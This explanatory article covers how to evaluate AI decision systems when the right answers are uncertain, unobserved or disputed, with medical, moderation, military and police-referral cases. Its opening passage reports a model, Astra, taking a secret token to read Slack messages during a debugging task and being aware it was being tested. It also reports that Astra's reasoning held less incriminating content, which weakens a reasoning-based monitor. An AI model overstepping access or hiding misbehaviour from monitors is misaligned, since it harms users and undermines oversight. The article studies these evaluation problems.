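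The replays were realistic but not perfect. When a judge model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model expressed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though this comparison can't rule out unexpressed awareness.

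A larger concern is that the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the number of flags would fall by the same amount even if behaviour hadn't changed. OpenAI replies that highly destructive actions can usually be recognised without the reasoning. That should be true of a deleted database, but less so of subtler misconduct.

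Replays also can't reveal errors that build up over several turns, because each replay starts from a conversation that an earlier model helped write. Someone also has to decide which errors are serious, and OpenAI counts behaviour that would surprise a reasonable user and draw a strong objection. In one flagged case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token to read the Slack messages. Some users would strongly object to that, while others would consider it part of debugging.

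## When experts disagree about what the right answer was

Experts disagree about whether taking that secret token was an error, but the methods described so far assume that someone can reliably say which of a system's decisions were wrong.

### Label errors can outnumber the system's own

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 0.1% of cases, and the labels are wrong in 1% of cases, independently of the system. System and label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

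measured error rate = 0.1% × 99% + 99.9% × 1% ≈ 1.1%

In about 91% of these disagreements, the system is right and the label is wrong. A system with a tenth as many errors would score 1.01%, so a tenfold improvement would barely change the score.

Subtracting the label errors works only if the evaluator knows their rate very precisely. If the measured error rate is 1.1%, an evaluator who thinks 0.9% of the labels are wrong will estimate the system's own error rate at 0.2%, while one who thinks 1.1% are wrong will estimate it at zero.

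A low base rate makes the problem worse. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is truly positive, and that the reference standard detects 95% of positives but wrongly marks 0.5% of negatives as positive. A perfect classifier would get these results on a million cases:

| | Reference says positive | Reference says negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Classifier does not flag | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
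| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Its apparent sensitivity is 950 / 5,945, or 16%, even though it found every real case. A classifier that copied all of the reference standard's mistakes would have an apparent sensitivity of 100%, but 84% of its flags would be wrong.

### Why labellers disagree

Labellers can disagree because one made a mistake, because they lack a fact that would settle the case, or because they hold different values or use different definitions. More labels can average out mistakes, and can supply missing facts if the new labellers have better evidence. If labellers differ about values, more labels only measure the split more precisely.

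*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could prevent this mistake. Other raters objected to replies that changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts who supplied the official labels considered those replies safe, but the rules didn't settle the matter. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

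Asking the same person twice helps to separate carelessness from opinion. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, two answers to the same question will differ with probability r:

r = 2p × (1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applied this to 1.8 million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. On comments that 55 to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which puts p at about 18%. Much of the disagreement on these comments therefore remains after allowing for carelessness.

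### Five AI tools in a hospital

Missing information was a large part of the problem at an American hospital that Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf observed for 11 months in 2019 (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021). The hospital's managers, most of them practising radiologists, were evaluating five AI tools. These outlined brain tumours, estimated the age of children's bones, looked for breast cancer in mammograms and in ultrasound images, and sorted chest X-rays by urgency.

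The tools' developers had reported high accuracy, usually as an AUC, the probability that a tool ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The mammogram tool's AUC was 0.93, 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. But all five tools did poorly in the hospital's own trials, and the managers began to ask how people had produced the labels.

The experts who labelled mammograms had not looked at the patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted people and software to work from the same evidence. Radiologists consider it malpractice to skip that comparison in practice. For breast cancer, a biopsy or a year of follow-up could have given better answers, at a cost. For bone age and the edges of brain tumours, further tests could add little certainty, and the profession's various standards gave different results. One manager said they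 did not know whether the radiologist was right.

The study doesn't establish that poor labels caused the poor results. The brain tumour tool, for example, had learned from research images that were much cleaner than the hospital's own. The tools are also several generations old, but the managers' response is still instructive. Despite their doubts, they took three of the five tools further. One was the chest X-ray tool, which they accepted because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the images. They could tolerate false alarms as long as it didn't miss urgent cases. Whether it meets that condition depends on how "urgent" is defined, and so do the under-triage rates that studies report.

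### Adjudication panels

The usual remedy for labellers' mistakes is an adjudication panel. Two people label each case separately, and a third decides the cases where they disagree.

A second opinion can help a lot, but how much depends on whether the second reader repeats the reference standard's mistakes. In the example with a million cases, suppose a second reader, as accurate as the reference standard, checks the 5,945 cases the standard marked positive, and a case counts as positive only if the reader agrees. If the reader's mistakes are independent of the standard's, about 903 real positives and 25 false ones remain, and the perfect classifier's apparent sensitivity rises from 16% to 97%. If the reader repeats half of the standard's false positives, about 2,500 false positives remain, and the apparent sensitivity rises only to 27%.

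Evaluators often judge a panel by how often its members agree, which can be misleading when errors are rare. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of three language models with human reviewers on 30 runs by software agents. In 24 runs (80%), the committee and the humans agreed on whether the agent had broken a rule. But the committee found only one of the five violations the humans found. It would have agreed with the humans in 25 runs (83%) if it had never reported a violation.

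*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The committee flagged three runs, so chance agreement was (5/30 × 3/30) + (25/30 × 27/30), or about 77%, and kappa was only 0.14. The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.52 before they resolved their differences. Thirty runs are too few for precise estimates, but enough to show that 80% agreement can be only slightly better than chance.

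### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

A simple panel gives every member one vote, even if some are much more accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They had in mind the errors that clinicians make in patient records. For yes-or-no labels, the method has four steps:

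1. Give each case a provisional answer, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these answers to estimate that rater's sensitivity and false positive rate. Estimate the base rate from the same answers.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

In Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation of a software version, step 2 is the "M-step" and step 3 the "E-step".

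Step 3 uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem again, with one multiplication per rater. A rater who didn't flag the case multiplies the odds by (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false positive rate). Suppose that 10% of cases are positive. A careful rater, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, flags a case. Two careless raters, with rates of 60% and 20%, do not. The odds are:

0.1/0.9 × 0.95/0.01 × (0.4/0.8)² ≈ 2.6

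This is a probability of about 73% that the case is positive, so the careful rater outweighs the other two.

Dawid and Skene's method belongs to a family called *latent class models*, in which "latent" means that nobody observes the true class. Medical researchers use them to assess diagnostic tests that have no perfect reference standard. With three tests and a base rate of π, the expected share of patients who test positive on all three is:

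π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃

Three tests have eight possible combinations of results. The shares of patients with each combination must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the base rate, three sensitivities and three false positive rates. Researchers can usually solve for all of them if they can assume the tests do better than chance. Two tests in a single group of patients provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, which leaves many possible solutions.

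Multiplying the rates assumes that, among patients of the same true class, a mistake on one test doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. With three tests, estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven numbers, so you usually can't tell from the data if this assumption is wrong. A fourth test would provide extra numbers for checking the assumption.

The results can be badly wrong if raters share a blind spot. For example, a set of 100,000 radar tracks might include 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly jets that look just like missiles in the available data. Three analysts label both groups "missile" and everything else correctly. Since they agree on every track, a latent class model will estimate that there are 2,000 missiles and that the analysts make no mistakes. An adjudication panel will reach the same conclusion, because the third member has no disagreements to resolve. A classifier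 that recognises the jets will then appear to have a sensitivity of 50%.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use several language models as a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

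The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The panel's nine votes were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, by the formula used earlier for clustered test cases. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above about 2.6. Weighting the votes, including by Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

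People also disagree about some of the questions, so the models might have had trouble with the same hard cases. Kohli checked this and found that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

More capable models don't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of the original three models was still slightly more accurate than that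 of the mixed panel of 11, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

Sending experts only the cases on which models disagree saves them time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that three models' majority label became less accurate as their disagreement rose, so selecting cases by disagreement does find difficult ones, but it misses mistakes that all the models share. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

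Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to look for shared errors. This is good advice for common blind spots, but a set of 100 cases has a 61% chance of containing no examples of a blind spot that affects one case in 200. The trusted labels should also come from a different kind of evidence, such as a biopsy, since another person looking at the same image may make the same mistake.

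### When people want different rules

Even with perfect evidence, people could still disagree about what a platform should forbid. Gordon and colleagues removed the estimated effect of carelessness from toxicity ratings, then scored classifiers against each rater's settled opinion instead of the majority's. A real classifier's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73, and that of a hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority fell from 1 to 0.73. The same kind of hypothetical classifier for word meanings kept an accuracy of 99.7%, because people rarely disagree about what "java" means in a sentence.

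The size of the fall depends on how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness. A second way of estimating this gave the perfect toxicity classifier a score of 0.81 instead of 0.73. A platform could also object that it has to enforce one set of rules, even if some users dislike them. This is fair if moderators apply the rules consistently, but studies from 2026 suggest they often don't.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, all from before December 2022. About one in seven were in cases where moderators had taken opposite actions. Almost half of these actions were in cases that involved a bot, typically one that had mistakenly removed a harmless comment because it contained a forbidden word. Disputes between humans were harder, and the best of six language models scored 0.51 on them, against 0.61 on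 cases that humans had handled without dispute. The score is macro-F1, which combines positive predictive value with sensitivity and averages the result over both possible decisions. Guessing would earn about 0.5. The models saw the comment and the community's rules but not the surrounding conversation, so some of their difficulty came from missing information. They were also older or smaller models, such as GPT-5 Mini.

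Newer models do better on Bluesky, another social network. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's rules, and a third researcher settled differences between the first two. Kappa was 0.81, which is high for this kind of work. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% were unsafe. Gemini 3.5 found 67% of those, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's own system made no false flags in the sample but found only 12% of the unsafe posts.

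The labels were much less reliable on difficult posts. When two of the researchers chose the better of two models' conflicting decisions, their agreement was low (kappa 0.27). Because the sample contained so few unsafe posts, even a few disputed labels matter. Gemini's results imply about 18 correct flags and 15 false ones. If five of those 15 posts were relabeled unsafe, the positive predictive value would rise from 55% to 70%.

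Agreement with human moderators also can't show that a model has surpassed them. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that models matched the Bluesky moderation service's labels for rudeness 84 to 91% of the time, while human moderators matched one another 83 to 92% of the time. A model that agreed with the service in 88% of cases might be making better or worse decisions than a human moderator.

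*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) proposes scoring models separately on posts where labellers agree and posts where they don't. This seems the best approach for irreversible decisions too, because it gives the evaluator a meaningful error rate for clear cases and shows decision-makers how many cases depend on judgement. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests ways to detect contested posts automatically so that people can review them. The choice of model matters for this detection, since *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that training models to reason towards checkable answers made them worse at predicting human disagreement where it was high.

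Someone still has to decide the contested cases. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets moderators choose a "jury" of people whose views a classifier should follow. According to Stanford HAI, the moderators' juries changed 14% of toxicity decisions. If the decision is whether to report someone to the police, the choice of jury could affect far more people than the classifier's technical errors.

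### The Barisha strike

Military evaluators face the same problem with much less access to evidence. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in images, detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it.

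Two of the men in the vehicle died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If Maven's task was only to find vehicles, it succeeded. If the evaluator is assessing the whole process, including the commander's decision, whether the strike was an error depends on whether the men were civilians. The strike was not a mistake by the military's account, but it was a fatal false positive by Barakat's. Much of this dispute seems to come from missing information, since outsiders can't see the review's findings. A panel of officers who all worked from the same military file might be unanimous, but their agreement would add little if the file was wrong. A single strike also can't show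 whether Maven increased or reduced civilian harm overall.

Many disputes like this one can make official and independent counts of civilian deaths diverge. A count that follows the military's decision includes no civilian deaths from the attack on the vehicle, while one that accepts Barakat's account includes two. Suppose people report civilian deaths from 50 of a campaign's 1,000 strikes. The military accepts the reports for five of those strikes, and independent investigators find the reports for 30 credible. The share of strikes that killed civilians is 0.5% by the official count and 3% by the independent one.

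Each side may lack evidence that the other has. A military can study its own footage and records but may never interview survivors, while outside investigators can speak to survivors but seldom see the footage. An evaluator who can't resolve the disputes should publish the rate as a range, here from 0.5% counting only the accepted reports to 5% counting all of them. Even the 5% figure leaves out deaths that nobody reported. If a developer used only the official labels, the other 45 strikes would be labeled correct decisions, and a targeting system trained on that data could learn to recommend more like them.

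## When the outcome is never seen

The two sides in the Barisha dispute at least knew a strike had happened and could look for evidence about it. After most decisions nobody looks, and the decision often determines whether anyone does. A hospital examines the patients its software flags and sends the rest home. Users appeal when a platform removes their posts, but the platform may never learn of a harmful post it missed. In combat the pattern can be reversed, because a crew can identify an unknown aircraft it spared once the aircraft lands, but may be unable to identify one it destroyed.

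### Verification bias

Medical researchers speak of *verification bias* when a test's result influences which patients receive the reference standard. Suppose that software screens 10,000 patients. The hospital checks everyone it flags, and a random 1% of the others:

| | Ill | Not ill | Never checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 0 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 94 | 9,405 | 9,500 |

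The software flagged 100 of the 101 patients known to be ill, so its sensitivity appears to be 99%. Begg and Greenes proposed the usual correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it uses the checked patients to estimate how many of the unchecked ones are ill:

1. One in 95 of the checked, unflagged patients was ill. Among all 9,500 unflagged patients, that implies 100 ill people.
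2. The software flagged another 100 ill people, so about 200 patients were ill in total.
3. The corrected sensitivity is 100 / 200, or 50%.

The correction also lowers the false positive rate from 81% (400 / 494) among checked patients to about 4% (400 / 9,800).

The corrected sensitivity depends on a single patient. One case in 95 is compatible with an illness rate of about 0.03% to 5.7% among unflagged patients, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 16% to 98%. If that patient had been healthy, the corrected sensitivity would have been 100%, even though the software could still have missed three quarters of all cases.

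*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) discusses a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 women had the reference examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but if the test had missed one case among the women examined, that figure would have been 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated 5,000 patients, with doctors checking 10%, mostly those with high test scores. The corrected results were about as precise as results from 100 patients who were all checked.

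An evaluator should therefore put most of the effort into random checks of cases the system didn't flag. If the hospital in the example checked 950 unflagged patients and found ten ill, the estimate would still be 50%, but the interval would narrow to about 35% to 68%. Examining the flagged patients more thoroughly would hardly narrow it. Evaluators can check patients who scored just below the cut-off more often than others and re-weight the results, as long as every patient has a known chance of selection.

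The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who was checked. Suppose doctors had instead picked the 95 unflagged patients who looked most unwell, and found 20 ill. The same arithmetic would give an estimate of 2,000 missed patients and a sensitivity below 5%. If those 20 were the only ones the software missed, its real sensitivity would be 83%.

Some checks are too invasive for people who seem healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram, the reference test. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether evidence of a clot appeared later. This is better than ignoring those patients, but using a weaker standard for negative results tends to make a test look better than it is.

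### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Sometimes nobody can check a random sample, because the outcome can be seen only if someone makes a particular decision. A court learns whether a defendant would have missed the trial only if a judge releases that defendant. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses this example to explain the *selective labels* problem. The problem also arises in child protection, where a hotline may learn whether a child was in danger only if its staff investigate the call.

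The correction for verification bias doesn't work well here, because judges see things that aren't in the data. If a judge jails one of two defendants with identical records and releases the other, the reason may be something that happened in the courtroom. The released defendant's behaviour is then a poor guide to what the jailed one would have done.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges to address this problem. Suppose that a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 56 miss their trial. To test an algorithm, an evaluator has it choose the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants to jail. That leaves 700, as many as the strict judge released, and the court already knows whether each of them missed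 their trial. If 42 did, the algorithm did better than the strict judge, with 14 fewer missed trials.

The comparison assumes that the two judges received similar defendants, which random assignment makes likely. It also assumes that a defendant would have behaved the same way whichever judge ordered the release. That second assumption fails if the stricter judge imposes tougher release conditions, such as a curfew.

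Even if both assumptions hold, nobody knows what the 100 defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have done. The test keeps them in jail, so the algorithm benefits from the judge's decisions. An algorithm working alone might release 20 of them and jail 20 others instead. If all 20 it released missed their trials and the 20 it jailed would have appeared, its total would rise to 62, which is worse than the strict judge's. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible results when the judge has information that is missing from the data, and a single figure only under stronger assumptions.

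Emergency doctors and content moderators also differ in strictness, so evaluators could use the same method for them. The method can't help with cases that everyone decides the same way. If every doctor admits patients with a certain symptom, there will be no record of what happens when such a patient is sent home. Statistical corrections usually assume that every case has some chance of receiving a label. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases people find easiest may never receive one.

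*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using experts' judgement as the label where they consistently agree. In simulations, this method gave the best results except in its known failure mode. It seems sensible for obvious emergencies, but if the experts share a mistaken belief, the system will learn it and the evaluation will score it as correct.

### When an alert changes the outcome

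A hospital may check every patient its software flags and still misjudge how accurate the flags are, because treatment can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed them. Suppose the software warns of sepsis in 1,000 patients, 250 of whom would develop it without early treatment. If early treatment prevents 70 of these cases, only 180 will appear in the records. The positive predictive value will then seem to be 18% instead of 25%, and it would seem to be zero if doctors prevented every case.

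An alert can also create apparent successes. Many studies count a patient as septic if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics around the time the patient's organs began to fail. Suppose the same alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 patients whose organs are failing for other reasons. The records will count those patients as septic, and the positive predictive value will rise to 23%. This is close to the true figure only because two errors nearly cancel.

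The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model. The medical records company Epic Systems released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Several outside evaluations followed, including one by Wong and others in 2021, and many found that it performed poorly. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One possible reason for the poor performance is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so a warning based on that order may add nothing.

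Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better than the first at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the model had to give its warning before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. This is good evidence that the new version often detects sepsis before doctors act on it.

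The alerts were still mostly false. With the cut-off set to detect 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients met the definition of sepsis. The figure also depends on whether each patient or each score counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2 to 4% of the scores above the cut-off came in the four hours before sepsis began.

The 60% sensitivity excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who became septic in that hour without one. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed lowers the sensitivity there to about 42%. The study also couldn't include patients with untreated sepsis, whom a hospital would most want an alert to find, because the definition of sepsis requires cultures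 and antibiotics.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have influenced the labels and made the model look more accurate. They found no significant change in the share of patients labelled septic after the new version was introduced. That is somewhat reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, and sepsis cases prevented by the alerts could have offset any extra labels the alerts produced.

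Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided this problem. The researchers considered this ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital could also withhold a random share of alerts and compare the two groups of patients. In the example above, comparing 1,000 alerts shown with 1,000 withheld would reveal the difference between 180 and 250 cases, leaving aside any extra labels. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, so few hospitals would withhold alerts they trusted. Withholding alerts would be easier to justify for scores near the cut-off, where it's unclear whether an alert helps.

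### Do successful appeals measure wrongful removals?

A platform can't examine every removal again, but it can count how often users appeal and win. Suppose that it removes 100,000 posts, users appeal against 2,000 of the removals, and it restores 1,000 posts. It could report an error rate of 1% of removals or 50% of appeals. Neither is necessarily the share of removals that were wrong, which depends on how many wronged users succeed:

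wrongful removals = successful appeals / share of wrongful removals that users successfully appeal

If users successfully appeal half of all wrongful removals, the platform wrongly removed 2,000 posts, or 2%. If they do so for one in 20, it wrongly removed 20,000, or 20%. (Both figures assume that the platform restores only posts that it should.)

Raw counts of successful appeals can be misleading. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, decided 88% of some 10,200 disputes in the user's favour from April 2025 to March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Most of those users won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. In the nearly 3,000 cases where reviewers saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

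There is even less evidence for suspended accounts. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those suspensions. This is verification bias again, except that the platform under review controls which cases the reviewers can check. The 35% is too low if platforms are more willing or able to supply material when they were right, but it could be too high if they are better at finding material for recent, hasty decisions.

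In the year to September 2026, the centre received 43,000 disputes, and the share overturned after review rose to 74% (Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026)). Platforms may have become worse at moderation, but the mix of cases also changed, with fraud and scams becoming the largest category of eligible disputes from April. In the earlier report, the centre had disagreed with platforms in 36 of the 45 cases where they left up alleged fraud.

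Those fraud cases show that people sometimes challenge a platform for leaving a post up, but they have to see the post first and then persist. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), reporting illegal content to Meta, which owns both services, used to take 11 to 20 clicks. Meta has now made a binding commitment to put the reporting tool within two clicks. Reports could therefore rise next year even if the amount of illegal content stays the same.

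Other people get a review because they know someone at the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, examined an Instagram account that had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that Meta reviewed these threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Without those contacts, Meta's records might have shown no error.

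Wrongful bans are hard to count for similar reasons. In 2025, more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had banned them unfairly, many for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Instagram banned one of them, a former London teacher whom the BBC calls Ryan, in May, and the BBC understands that a human moderator confirmed the decision in June. In late July, Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned him again (BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*). An evaluator would have counted the original ban as correct if they used the June review as ground truth, but as an error if they used the July apology.

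Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts. We can't tell from the complaints how common wrongful bans are, because they come from people who contacted a journalist, and Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. But the complaints are strong evidence that Meta's appeals process misses some errors, since Meta often reversed bans only after the BBC raised them.

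The problem continued into 2026. The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments on its case, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Some said they had been unable to appeal. The Board has no authority to take such complaints as appeals, and Appeals Centre Europe excludes disputes about child sexual abuse material, so the most damaging accusation is one of the hardest to have reviewed. In December, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) listed unjustified bans among the problems that Meta's new EU commitments leave unsolved.

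Successful appeals help a platform find and correct individual mistakes, but to estimate its error rate, it should review random samples of its bans, its removals and the posts it left up. Reviewers shouldn't know the original decision. The random sample of Bluesky posts described in the previous section did part of this, and revealed misses that appeals against removals could not have shown.

### Reporting a user to the police

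On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before dying by suicide (DW). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time for a police referral. After police named the attacker, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

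OpenAI had already loosened its criteria in the months before the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for an account to be referred, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

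Was the original decision an error? It was a missed attacker if the evaluator judges by the outcome. If the question is whether the reviewers followed their rules, they may have been right, and the rules were at fault. Either way, the case became known only because the worst happened. The other possible outcomes are much harder to see:

| | The user would have attacked | The user would not have attacked |
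|---|---|---|
| Company tells the police | Police may prevent the attack, so the report can look like a false alarm | The report looks like a false alarm |
| Company doesn't tell the police | An attack may reveal the miss | Usually nobody learns anything |

A company that learns only from attacks will see which attackers it failed to report, but not the harm done by reporting too many people. OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 1,000 users a year write messages as worrying as the attacker's, and one of them would go on to kill. Reporting all 1,000 would mean 999 needless reports. By the earlier rule for acting, this is worthwhile only if missing an attacker is more than 999 times as bad as a needless report, or about 2,000 times if the police could stop only half of such attacks. Many people would accept that ratio if a report led to a quiet conversation,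 but fewer would if it led to an armed search.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users or fewer. The count doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many dangerous people OpenAI didn't report. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

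That report would be much more informative if it included how many accounts reviewers considered and what the police found. A weapon or a written plan is evidence that a referral was justified, even if no attack follows. Police would have to share their findings, and finding nothing wouldn't prove that the person was harmless.

The cases that OpenAI didn't refer are harder to check. A hospital can give a blood test to a random sample of unflagged patients with little harm, but sending the police to a random sample of unreported users would inflict the harm that a cautious referral policy is meant to avoid. OpenAI could instead ask outside experts to read a random sample of these conversations without knowing what its reviewers decided. The experts could find cases where the reviewers misapplied the rules, but they would be judging from the same messages, and in most cases nobody would learn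 what the user intended.

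## What each study design shows about medical triage

Researchers can study missed emergencies more easily than missed attackers because hospitals can follow up their patients. They test AI triage on written cases, on past hospital records, by running a system silently alongside normal care, and in randomised trials. The later designs in this list are closer to real care but take longer and cost more. Most published evidence on chatbots comes from written cases.

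### Written cases

A *vignette* is a written case describing a patient whose correct level of urgency experts have agreed on beforehand. For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. In 50 of them, the patient needed an ambulance or an emergency department immediately. Two respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a third settled important disagreements. An error counted as severe if the advice was at least two levels too low on a five-level scale, or recommended delayed or routine care in an emergency.

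| Chatbot | Under-triaged, of 50 | 95% interval | Severely under-triaged, of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 (8%) | 2% to 19% | 1 (2%) | 0.05% to 11% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 (16%) | 7% to 29% | 3 (6%) | 1% to 17% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 (22%) | 12% to 36% | 5 (10%) | 3% to 22% |

ChatGPT's true rate of severe under-triage on questions like these could be 1 in 1,000, which a health service might accept, or 1 in 10, which it would reject.

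The published counts also don't account for every answer to the 50 high-risk questions. ChatGPT gave acceptable advice on 42 and under-triaged four, which leaves four. These can't be over-triage, because the questions were already at the highest level. Only two of ChatGPT's 150 answers gave no clear recommendation, so at least two of the four are unexplained. If those two were under-triage, the under-triage rate would be 12% instead of 8%.

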